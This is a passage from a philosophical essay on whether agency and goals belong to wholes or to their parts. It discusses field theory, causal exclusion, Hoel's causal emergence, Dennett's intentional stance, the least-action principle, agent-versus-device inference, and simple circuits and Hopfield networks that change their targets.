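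Wentworth's outline is more useful on how parts without goals could form a whole that has one. In it, early cells acquire a membrane and ways of moving chemicals across it. Their behavior comes to depend on what they detect. Some molecular circuits have two stable states and stay in whichever one the last signal put them in, which gives the cell a memory. The cell's trade-offs between resources also become consistent, which Wentworth says implies prices. A cell that always gives up the same amount of one nutrient for a given amount of another acts as if it had put a price on both. None of these steps requires a component to have a goal. Wentworth warns that the lectures are full of guesswork and that much of the material is probably wrong, but he thinks it is wrong in ways that show what an answer would look like.

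### Guidance from a larger structure

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that something outside a part directs it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they describe goal-directed behaviour by two features, which Fulda also uses. A thing shows persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity if it finds that course from different starting points. Their field theory explains both features by a larger structure, the field, that surrounds the thing and directs it. The field can be a pattern of light, sound or chemicals, and it need not have intentions.

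Their main example is a dung beetle that has taken a ball of dung and must get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It keeps to a straight line over stones and through grass by following polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way out. Their brains still worked but held no information about which way led away from the pile. A fixed programme of steps could not replace the light, because the first bump would send the beetle permanently off course.

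Babcock and McShea apply the same reasoning to embryos. Genes make chemicals whose concentrations rise and fall across many cells at once. When a cell strays, signals from this larger pattern nudge it back. The cell's genes cannot guide it, because they contain no information about its position in the embryo. Levin cites similar facts as evidence that tissues have goals, whereas field theory explains them with only a chemical gradient and cells that respond to it. For step 4, this means that a part can do the right thing for the whole even when the information about what is right lies outside the part.

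Being goal-directed requires very little on this theory. A rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed because gravity directs it to the bottom, and presumably an atom in the rock is too. The rock is not an agent, because agency requires the directing field to lie inside the thing that moves. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who both move away from the shore. The first is carried out by a current, which is not part of her. The second swims out to escape noisy children, and the patterns of brain activity that make up her wish for quiet direct the smaller centres that control her muscles. Even a bacterium is a modest agent in this sense, because it controls its own flagellum, the tail that propels it.

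Critics find field theory too permissive, and the atom illustrates why. An atom's electrons are small things inside a larger electric field, and the field is inside the atom, so the theory taken literally implies that the atom directs part of itself. Babcock and McShea can reply that agency comes in degrees and grows with the number and depth of such nested layers, so an atom would have very little. But Levin also holds that atoms have very little agency, which is a weaker claim than that they have none.

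The field may also explain only part of goal-directed behaviour. Desert ants use polarised light to walk home, so the same sky can lead one insect away from a place and another back to it. The light supplies a direction, but whether the insect wants to leave or return depends on the insect. Babcock and McShea partly accept this, saying that knowing the field is not enough to tell whether a given thing will behave in a goal-directed way.

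### Whether the goals of wholes cause anything

If only wholes have goals, those goals should affect what happens. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument holds that they have no effect unless they are identical to something physical. By this argument, a runner's wish to catch a train can make her legs move only if the wish is identical to something physical.

1. Her wish depends on a physical state of her brain, *P*.
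2. Physics is complete, so the movement of her legs already has a sufficient physical cause, which here is *P*.
3. The wish is not identical to *P*, because a slightly different brain state would have given her the same wish.
4. Her legs do not move for two separate and sufficient reasons, in the way that a man can die from two bullets that hit him at once.

The wish therefore adds nothing to what *P* already causes. One can avoid this conclusion by identifying the wish with *P*, but then the higher level contains nothing that the lower one lacks.

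Kim accepted that large things have powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can break a toe that none of its atoms could break. Mossio, Bich and Moreno make a stronger claim in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013). They argue that a configuration has irreducible properties because its parts stand in certain relations, and that these properties give it causal powers of its own. In a living thing, these powers constrain what the parts do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of the runner as a heap of separate atoms. But Kim can include the relations between her neurons in *P*, and his argument still works.

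Christian List disputes the second half of step 2. He and Peter Menzies proposed that a cause is something that makes a difference. *C* causes *E* if *E* would happen given *C* and would not happen without *C*. The runner's wish passes this test, since without it she would have walked. Her exact brain state, *P*, fails because if one neuron had fired a millisecond later, she would not have been in *P* but would still have wanted the train and run. On this account, her wish caused her to run, rather than *P*. This result depends on the case. If her running had depended on the exact firing of that neuron, the exact brain state would have been the cause.

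Kim would not accept this notion of cause. For him, a cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball pushes another, and the pushing in the runner's body happens between molecules. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a cause is what makes a difference to an effect or what produces it. Biologists who run experiments mostly look for differences, by changing one thing and seeing whether the result changes, and on that understanding of cause List has the stronger argument.

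List's second argument concerns what is possible at each level. A macro variable *M* = *m*(*s*) can have the same value for many different microstates *s*. Suppose that two microstates both count as "the runner stands at the corner", and that physical law leads from the first to a left turn and from the second to a right turn. Each microstate has only one possible future, but the macro state has two because it leaves open which microstate she is in. Both turns are therefore open to the runner when she is described as an agent, although only one is possible when she is described as a collection of atoms. List concludes that a person who searches the physics for goals and choices, and finds none, has looked at the wrong level. In his view, goals are real because the best explanations of human behaviour require them. Fulda makes a similar demand on any theory of agency, but adds that the theory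 must also say what realises the agent physically.

This argument strongly supports the claim that the runner has goals, but only partly supports the view that parts have none. List's test for a real goal is whether good explanations need it. Physicists do not need goals to explain an iron atom. It is still disputed whether immunologists need them to explain a neutrophil. If they do, the neutrophil has goals on the same grounds as the runner.

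### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, has tried to measure whether a higher level of a system has more causal power than a lower one. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, his theory of causal emergence rejects the argument that agents cannot exist because atoms lack agency. Agency may exist at higher levels even if it is absent among atoms.

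Hoel's measure is effective information. Take a system with *n* possible states and imagine setting it to each of them in turn. Let *E*ᵢ be the probabilities of its next state after one has set it to state *i*, and let *A* be the average of all these. Then

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*(*E*ᵢ ‖ *A*),

where *D*(*E*ᵢ ‖ *A*) = Σⱼ *E*ᵢ(*j*) log₂[*E*ᵢ(*j*)/*A*(*j*)] is the divergence of one state's effects from the average effect, in bits. The figure is high if each state has reliable effects that differ from those of the others. It is zero if setting the state makes no difference to what follows.

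Hoel's simplest example is a system with four states. From any of the first three, *a*, *b* and *c*, the system moves to *a*, *b* or *c* with probability 1/3 each. From the fourth, *d*, it always stays in *d*.

- The average effect *A* gives each state a probability of 1/4.
- For *a*, *b* and *c*, the divergence is log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)], or about 0.415 bits.
- For *d*, it is log₂[1/(1/4)], which is 2 bits.
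- The mean is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

Grouping *a*, *b* and *c* into a single state *p* leaves two states, *p* and *d*, each of which leads to itself with certainty. Each state has probability 1/2 in the average effect, so both divergences are log₂ 2 and effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the fine one because the detail it leaves out was noise. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

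The result does not depend on randomness. If *a*, *b* and *c* all lead to *a* with certainty, the fine description again scores 0.81 bits and the coarse one 1 bit. This time the fine description scores lower because three different causes have the same effect.

The most damaging criticism is that both results depend on how one weights the states. The fine calculation gives *d* a weight of 1/4, while the coarse one gives it 1/2. With the coarse weights throughout (1/6 each for *a*, *b* and *c*, and 1/2 for *d*), the fine description of the first example also scores exactly 1 bit. With the fine weights throughout, both descriptions score 0.81 bits. Grouping states can never raise the score under a fixed weighting, so the entire gain in the example comes from changing the weights between the two descriptions.

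Hoel compares the change of weights to coding a message for a noisy telephone line. An engineer can send more information by avoiding signals that the line confuses, and a higher-level description similarly avoids distinctions that the system blurs. The comparison is apt, but it suggests a more modest conclusion. A good code lets people use a line's full capacity but doesn't increase it, and the four-state system could already carry one bit before anyone grouped its states.

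The choice of grouping is also a problem. Grouping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* gives the coarse description a score of only about 0.08 bits. Hoel chooses the grouping with the highest score, but there are 15 possible groupings for four states and more than 100,000 for ten. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object that for some groupings, it is unclear what it means to set the coarse state. To put the system into "*c* or *d*", an experimenter has to choose one of the two, and because they have different effects, averaging over them gives a number that describes neither.

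Even a perfect score would not show that a system has goals. In the example, *p* stays *p* and *d* stays *d* forever, but an untouched light switch also stays in the same state, and it has no goals. Hoel's argument for agents also relies on the facts that an organism keeps replacing its atoms and reaches the same result by different paths. Relations between its atoms therefore soon break down, while relations between its large-scale states last. This makes organisms likely places to find causal emergence, but finding causal emergence in a system does not show that the system is an agent. Hoel regards purposiveness as a matter of degree and thinks that humans may have orders of magnitude more of it than a bacterium.

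In 2025, Hoel published a revised theory, Causal Emergence 2.0. It combines two properties of a cause, how reliably it brings about its effect and how specific the effect is to it, into a score from zero to one. With equal weights, the fine description in the first example scores about 0.41 and the coarse one scores 1. Giving both descriptions the same weights no longer removes the gap, since the fine score rises only to 0.5 with the coarse weights. The gap remains because the score divides effective information by the most that a description with that many states could carry, which is two bits for four states and one bit for two. A description that carries one bit out of a possible one therefore scores higher than a description that carries one bit out of a possible two, although it is not obvious that it does more causing.

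Hoel used to look for the single level with the highest score. His revised theory also credits each level with what it adds to the levels below it, so causal contributions can come from many levels of a system. A runner, her muscle cells and their mitochondria could each contribute something. This allows the runner more of a causal role than Kim does, but it gives no reason to think that whatever is special about wholes begins at her level.

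## The view that agency depends on the description, and what follows for atoms

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He also tells a story that looks awkward for this view. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump from lightning. The electrician said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but sometimes something tricks it into taking a worse one, so the owner should make a better path more obvious to it. The advice is sound, and if lightning meets Dennett's condition even slightly, atoms may too.

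### Dennett's case for the intentional stance

The intentional stance predicts what a thing will do from what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can sense. Its predictions are seldom exact, but they rule out many possibilities. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and an observer who assumes the player wants to win can ignore the others.

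Dennett raises an obvious counterexample to his own view. We could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, animals and some machines, the intentional stance gives predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

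That reply seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people by tracking every particle in their bodies, and who would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, these Martians can predict each movement of his fingers. But countless other movements, even by other people, would also have been orders for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks the Martians would miss this pattern, which List's argument about levels also uses. Whether the stance works does not depend on whether we choose to adopt it.

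Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used information theory to make "works" more exact. Sending a picture made of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few strays, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so whether a pattern is real doesn't depend on who is looking.

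However, people usually want a short description that is roughly right, and here the observer's choices do matter. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones ignores as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his calculations take far longer, and both men get rich. Dennett says two people could interpret someone's beliefs in this way, predict her actions about equally well for years, and disagree about one momentous act, with no deeper fact to settle which of them was right about her beliefs.

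Which description suits an observer depends on how much errors would harm that observer and how much effort the calculations would take, but a description's rate of success depends on neither. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks the word "stance" hides this difference and makes Dennett sound more permissive than he is.

Dennett's best example for the relation between parts and wholes is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of squares, each on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on, and any other square turns off. Some arrangements of squares glide across the grid, and others destroy these gliders. In principle, one can use such pieces to build a general-purpose computer that could play chess, though it would need about ten trillion squares.

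Someone who knew the arrangement was built to play chess could predict its next move by working out the best move for White, instead of applying the rule to trillions of squares over a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

Each square behaves as step 1 of the argument describes, following one rule without exception. As with the electron and Coulomb's law, adding that it intends to do so predicts nothing more. For the whole machine, "it wants to win" saves an enormous amount of work. Step 4 then becomes a claim about descriptions: ascribing the goal pays for the machine and for none of its squares. This is easier to defend than the claim that the squares really lack the goal, and someone can check it without first settling what goals are. (Hoel's causal emergence also ranks levels of description,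 but by causal power rather than by cost.)

### Frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act by receiving rewards. They adopt a definition from Xabier Barandiaran and others, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call a set of four such choices a frame.

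Abel and colleagues' argument about boundaries uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. One can also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice changes some quantities, such as the program's best policy. This is the least surprising of the four claims, since a different boundary defines a different system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and do not rely on boundaries alone.

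On the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall moves, but the movement did not start in the wall. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who have a method for finding decision-makers in a causal model, acknowledge that its results depend on which variables the model contains.

Goals are a harder problem, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals, we need a principle from outside the system, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.

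Abel and colleagues' account of adaptation bears directly on step 1. A fixed rule that gives an output for every input can correctly be described as adapting, because its output changes whenever the input changes, or as never adapting, because the same input always gives the same output. Likewise, a mitochondrion changes if we look at its output and stays the same if we look at its rule, so the claim that "it always does the same thing" is already made within a frame.

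The paper acknowledges that it contains no formal definition of a frame and no proof. The step from the four properties to agency also needs an extra assumption. If an atom counted as the source of its motion only in frames where it had no goal, it would not be an agent in any frame, even though both properties varied between frames. The conclusion follows if one can make the four choices independently, as the paper seems to intend.

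I would not follow them in calling the choices arbitrary.

 

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame, whereas nobody has such rules for agency. Still, frames that disagree about agency need not be equally good. For example, a frame that attributes goals to a lectern is a poor one. Abel and colleagues suggest using predictive power to choose between frames, but leave the comparison to later work.

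### Why every behaviour fits some goal

The problem with the rock's goals is general. Suppose a thing responds to each input *x* with the output *b*(*x*). There are two easy ways to find a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that this behaviour maximises.

- Give every outcome the same score, *U*(*x*, *y*) = 0. Every output is then optimal, including *b*(*x*).
- Give a score of 1 to whatever the thing does and 0 to everything else, so that *U*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* = *b*(*x*), and 0 otherwise. Now *b*(*x*) is the only optimal output.

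Reinforcement learning researchers have known about the constant function since they first tried to infer rewards from behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that it makes no false predictions but also no informative ones. The tailor-made function predicts perfectly, but writing it down requires already knowing *b*, so it saves no work.

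An atom's fixed intention is a goal defined to match its behavior. The atom intends to do whatever physical law makes it do, and under different laws it would have a different intention that was just as fixed. This is enough for step 2 as worded, but the same method would also give the lectern intentions. A mitochondrion is a better candidate because "it makes ATP" is much shorter than an account of its chemistry. But the design stance, which describes a thing by its function, gives the same short description without attributing beliefs or desires.

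### The principle of least action

Physics has a principle that seems to give atoms a less contrived goal. Suppose that someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. Imagine all the ways in which the ball could have moved between the throw and the catch. For each one, take the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at every moment and add this up over the flight:

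*S* = ∫ (½*mv*² − *V*) d*t*.

The total *S* is the action. According to the principle in its popular form, the ball takes the path with the least action.

If the ball weighs one kilogram and gravity is rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the action for paths of the form *x*(*t*) = *ht*(2 − *t*), which rise to a height of *h* metres and come down again, is *S* = (4*h*² − 40*h*)/3. The action is −32 for heights of 4 and 6 metres, and reaches its lowest value, about −33.3, at 5 metres. The ball does rise 5 metres. It looks as if it had compared the paths and picked the one with the least action. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle in the 1740s, saw it as evidence of a wise creator.

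The name promises more than the mathematics delivers. The action on the true path has to be stationary, which means that a tiny change to the path makes no difference to it, to a first approximation. The bottom of a valley is flat in this sense, but so is the top of a mountain pass. For a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, adding a small bump ε sin(π*t*/*T*) to a true path of duration *T* changes the action by

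(ε²*T*/4)(*m*π²/*T*² − *k*).

This is negative once *T* is longer than half an oscillation, so another path has less action than the one the weight takes. Atoms in a molecule vibrate much like weights on springs, many trillions of times a second. If their goal were the least action, they would fail to reach it over any period longer than a tiny fraction of a second.

The calculation also starts from the end point. The physicist specifies that the ball is back in the hand after two seconds and works out how it got there. If a ceiling stops the ball at three metres, the ball does not adjust its motion to reach the hand on time, and the physicist has to specify a different end point. Any later point on the flight would have worked equally well, so the principle does not identify any of them as the ball's goal.

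Nor does the ball need information about the future. Requiring the action to be stationary leads to Newton's law,

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −d*V*/d*x*,

which gives the ball's acceleration from the forces where it is now. With its present position and speed, this yields the same path. The two formulations are about equally short, so length alone gives no reason to prefer the one without a goal. But someone who wants to know where the ball will be in two seconds can start from Newton's law, whereas the action calculation needs that answer as an input.

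In the nineteenth century, Gaston Darboux showed that, under mild conditions, every equation for the acceleration of something moving along a line can be derived by making some quantity stationary. Like the tailor-made utility function, such a quantity can be found to fit each case. In more dimensions, some equations cannot be derived this way, so the principle does have physical content, but that content concerns the form of the laws and gives no evidence of a purpose.

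Even the idea that a real atom chooses a path is doubtful. In Richard Feynman's formulation of quantum mechanics, every path contributes to the result, and the contributions mostly cancel except near paths where the action is stationary. Large objects follow those paths because of this cancellation, without anything comparing the alternatives.

### Obstacles and unity

William James proposed a test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card indefinitely. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet, whereas Romeo varies his path to reach a fixed end.

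An iron atom behaves like the filings. Its neighbours may jostle it past the edge of the card, but only by luck. A thermostat does somewhat better. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer and may still bring the room to the set temperature, but it has no other way to heat the room if the boiler breaks.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often when food is increasing. This behaviour will take it round a small obstacle, so it passes James's test to a modest degree. It cannot deliberately swim away from the food to get round a long wall, as Romeo could.

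Bennett suggests a stricter condition, that an explanation may appeal to a goal only if the goal unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. A predator gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. We can still predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow. Bennett contrasts the predator with a sea animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Since one trigger and one movement cover everything the sea animal does, saying that it wants food adds nothing to the explanation.

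Bennett says that thermostats fail this condition, and atoms clearly fail it too. *E. coli* closely resembles the sea animal. It has several kinds of receptor for different chemicals, but they all feed into one internal signal that controls how often it tumbles, so one chemical explanation covers its swimming towards food. Bennett allows that the condition is a matter of degree but insists that some things fall below the scale entirely, whereas Levin's continuum leaves unclear whether anything does.

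### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They treat a system as a device if they describe it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and as an agent if they describe it by a goal that it mostly pursues in the best way. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the behaviour that an observer has recorded. If *D* and *G* are the probabilities under all the device descriptions and all the agent descriptions, each weighted in advance, and the observer starts out undecided, then Bayes' rule gives

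P(agent | behaviour) = *G*/(*D* + *G*).

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices were rules that chose the next move based on the last move and whatever lay directly ahead. Each agent's goal was to reach a particular balloon. The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *G*, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
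|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

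Small gaps in these scores correspond to large odds. For the direct route to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. For the walk along the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" explains the triangle's route far better than a desire to avoid the walls does.

The change of balloon matters for step 3 of the argument. The agent description scored 30.3 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without this, it scored 92.1, which was worse than the device description. Similarly, an observer who assumed that people keep one goal for life might conclude that the runner, whose goal was her train on Monday and her dog on Tuesday, is not an agent.

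This method also handles both easy goals. Under a constant utility function all four moves are equally good, so each has a probability of 1/4. For the 25 steps in circles this gives a score of 25 ln 4, about 34.7, much worse than the device's 18.0. A tailor-made goal predicts well, but the observer can give long descriptions less weight in advance. One standard choice is to give a goal whose description takes ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so the penalty on a goal that describes the whole behaviour cancels whatever it gained by predicting that behaviour.

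The comparison favours describing a falling stone as a device. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. The same holds for an atom. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple.

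Orseau and colleagues did not test a bacterium. Its swimming would probably fit the device description better, because "tumble less when food is increasing" is a short rule that accounts for the jagged path, whereas an agent trying to reach the food would go fairly straight. The answer might change for an observer who also recorded how the cell handles oxygen, heat, poisons and several sugars. Each response would add to the list of rules, but a goal such as "survive and divide" would stay just as short. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It only reacts to the board, but its goal of winning is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, which is a huge list of numbers.

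The result depends on how the observer counts computation. If only the length of a description counts, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. That program has a fixed length, so the agent description can never win by more than that length, however much evidence comes in. Nozick's Martians, who calculate without effort, are in this position. If computing time counts as well, almost everything may look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning is left out of the comparison. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising long goals more heavily to compensate. Once an observer has decided how to weigh description length and computing time, the comparison has a definite answer, but the system under observation does not determine those weights.

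### Behaviour that varies with context

Jørgensen and colleagues take another approach, in a paper mainly about when a group counts as one agent. In their models, every variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, which says how to act on what the decision-maker observes. A context *c* is a setting of all the other mechanisms. For a utility function *U*, the best policies in that context are

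BR(*c*) = the policies *s* that maximise E[*U* | *s*, *c*].

Something is an agent with utility *U* if its policy is one of the best in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if, in addition, there are at least two contexts in which it responds differently to the same observations. (The definition also allows other standards of rationality in place of the best response.)

A context is easy to confuse with an input. A thermostat that turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm is following one policy with two inputs. Connecting its switch to a cooler would change the context. The thermostat would still close the switch in a cold room, making the room colder, so its policy would not have changed. This follows Kenton's idea, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also adopts, that an agent would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently.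 In terms of rule and state, a non-trivial agent is one whose rule changes.

An atom fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat. It responds to a given force in the same way however we rearrange its surroundings. A single *E. coli* cell does little better. Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, and a cell in a dish of such a chemical does not learn to stop. A population could pass the test, because over many generations mutants that ignored the chemical might take over.

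Requiring behaviour to vary excludes things that have a real goal and one best way of pursuing it, along with things that have no goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects decide separately whether to confess, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If the contexts are the other suspect's possible policies, a perfectly selfish and rational player confesses in all of them. Because the player's policy never varies, the player is not a non-trivial agent under the definition. Adding contexts in which confessing brings a longer sentence would solve the problem, because a rational player would not confess in those.

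An atom can also qualify as a non-trivial agent, depending on the choice of contexts. Suppose an iron atom's decision is whether to move left or right, and its utility is higher the closer it gets to a magnet. There are two contexts, with the magnet on the left or on the right, and the model does not include the magnet's position among the atom's inputs. The atom moves towards the magnet in both contexts, so it qualifies because it makes the best response each time and its behaviour varies. If the modeller treats the magnet's position as an input instead, the atom has the same policy in both contexts and does not qualify, even though the atom itself has not changed.

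A third context, in which James's card blocks the direct path to the magnet, is evidence against the atom being an agent in either model. The best response is now to move away from the magnet first, but the atom presses against the card. A defender could change the atom's utility to "moves the way the force pulls it", which fits all three contexts. This is the tailor-made goal again, and the definition does not penalize it. The penalty has to come from a comparison like Orseau's, because this goal takes at least as long to state as the law of force and predicts nothing more.

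## How a whole can change its goal while its parts keep to their functions

Two logic gates wired together can change a heater's target temperature while each gate keeps following the same rule. Engineers call such a pair a latch and use it to store a single bit. It is simple enough that one can follow every step of the change.

### A heater with one bit of memory

A NOR gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are 0, and otherwise it is 0. In a latch, the output of each gate serves as one of the other's inputs. If *Q* and *P* are the outputs, and *S* and *R* are the two remaining inputs, then

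*Q* = NOR(*R*, *P*) and *P* = NOR(*S*, *Q*).

A heater runs whenever the room is colder than its target, which is 18 degrees when *Q* is 0 and 22 degrees when *Q* is 1. The table shows the effect of a short pulse along *S*. Each gate takes a moment to respond to new inputs.

| Moment | *S* | *R* | *P* | *Q* | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pulse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| The pulse arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
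| The *P* gate responds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The *Q* gate responds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| After the pulse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

The pulse gives the *P* gate the inputs 1 and 0, so its output falls to 0. Both inputs of the *Q* gate are now 0, so its output rises to 1. When the pulse ends, the *P* gate still receives a 1 from *Q*, so *P* stays at 0, *Q* stays at 1, and the target stays at 22 until someone sends a pulse along *R*.

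Throughout, each gate outputs the NOR of its inputs after its usual short delay, and the wiring stays the same. The first and last rows differ only in the gates' states, since *P* and *Q* have swapped values. The whole has a new target because its parts are in new states, so supervenience holds.

The pulse changes the temperature that the heater restores. The heater brings the room back to 18 degrees if someone opens a window before the pulse, and to 22 if someone opens it afterwards. This would puzzle an observer who can see the room and the wires *S* and *R* but not the gates, because both wires carry 0 on both occasions. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, thinks that talk of agency starts from situations like this, where a hidden internal state makes a system behave differently from what its visible circumstances suggest.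 He adds that the hidden state must also make the behaviour better in some sense.

The heater's goal can also be described as never having changed. Its rule all along was "heat to 22 if the last pulse came along *S*, and to 18 if it came along *R*", which is as fixed as NOR. The original argument is weak because it describes the parts by their rules and the whole by its state, when both have constant rules and changing states. Even the runner may have a single fixed rule that covers trains and dogs. So the contrast between constant parts and a changeable whole does not by itself show that wholes are a different kind of thing. The remaining difference is practical, since a gate's rule fits on one line and nobody can write down the runner's.

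### New connections

A system can also acquire a new target because the connections among its parts change. A simple example is the kind of network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Suppose it has three units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and a weighted connection joins each pair. From time to time, each unit multiplies the states of the other two by the weights of its connections to them and adds the results. It turns on if the total is positive, turns off if it is negative, and stays as it is if the total is zero.

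If all three weights are 1 and all the units are on, every total is 2 and nothing changes. If someone switches one unit off, its total is still 2, so it comes back on. The other two have totals of 0 and stay on. The network therefore restores "all on" after any single error.

Now suppose someone changes both of unit 3's weights to −1. Units 1 and 2 have totals of 0 and stay on, but unit 3 has a total of −2 and turns off. The new pattern, "on, on, off", is stable, and the network corrects any single error in it, as it did with the old pattern. The units have applied the same threshold rule throughout.

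Hopfield described this with an energy function,

*E* = −(*w*₁₂*s*₁*s*₂ + *w*₁₃*s*₁*s*₃ + *w*₂₃*s*₂*s*₃),

where *s* stands for the states and *w* for the weights. No unit's update ever raises *E*, so the network moves downhill until it cannot go any lower. With the old weights, "all on" has an energy of −3, the lowest possible. With the new weights its energy is 1, and "on, on, off" has −3. The states move over a landscape, and the weights determine its shape.

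The network's target changed, but whether any of its parts changed depends on how the network is divided into parts. If only the units are parts, their rules stayed the same and the relations between them changed, which supervenience allows. A list of the units and their rules would then leave out the network's target. If the connections are parts too, one of the parts has changed. If the weights belong to the units, unit 3 has a new rule, because it used to follow the others and now does the opposite.

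In living things, connections are physical objects. A gap junction between two cells consists of proteins in both their membranes, and a synapse includes a piece of each neuron, so biologists would have good reason to count connections as parts. At the molecular level, a change in a connection's weight is a change of state like the latch's, though usually slower. The useful distinction is between fast changes that leave the landscape unchanged and slow ones that reshape it.

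A unit can also keep its rule and still change its job. Watson gives the example of a network with two intermediate units and an output that should be on when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. In one solution, the first unit detects "B without A", the second detects "A without B", and the output is on if either of them is. In another, the first detects "A or B", the second detects "not both", and the output is on only if both units are. Both solutions give the same output for all four combinations of inputs. The first unit could have any of eight jobs, as long as the second unit and the output complement it. So if a part's function is what it contributes to the whole, neither its own rule nor the whole's task is enough to determine that function.

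### Learning and the goals of the parts

Watson asks when a whole is more of an agent than its parts. Suppose all three weights in the small network are −1, so that each unit tends to differ from the other two. Each unit has only two possible states, so at least one pair must match, and physicists call the remaining conflict frustration. A large network can settle into many arrangements, some with much less frustration than others. If it only makes changes that reduce frustration, it stops at the first arrangement that no single change can improve.

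In simulations that Watson describes, occasional shocks scrambled the units' states, so the network settled into one arrangement after another. Meanwhile, its weights changed slightly by Hebbian learning, which makes a connection more positive when its two units are in the same state and more negative when they differ. The network visited arrangements with less frustration more often, because these tend to attract it from more starting points, and learning widened their reach further. After learning, the network found good arrangements more often, and Watson says that such learning can also favour good arrangements that the network has never visited. Frustration, measured by the original weights, sometimes rose before falling lower than it otherwise would have, which Watson compares to delayed gratification.

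In a related model, self-interested agents could choose how much attention to pay to each of their relationships. Each agent made these choices for its own benefit, without a teacher, and under some conditions the group's total utility rose.

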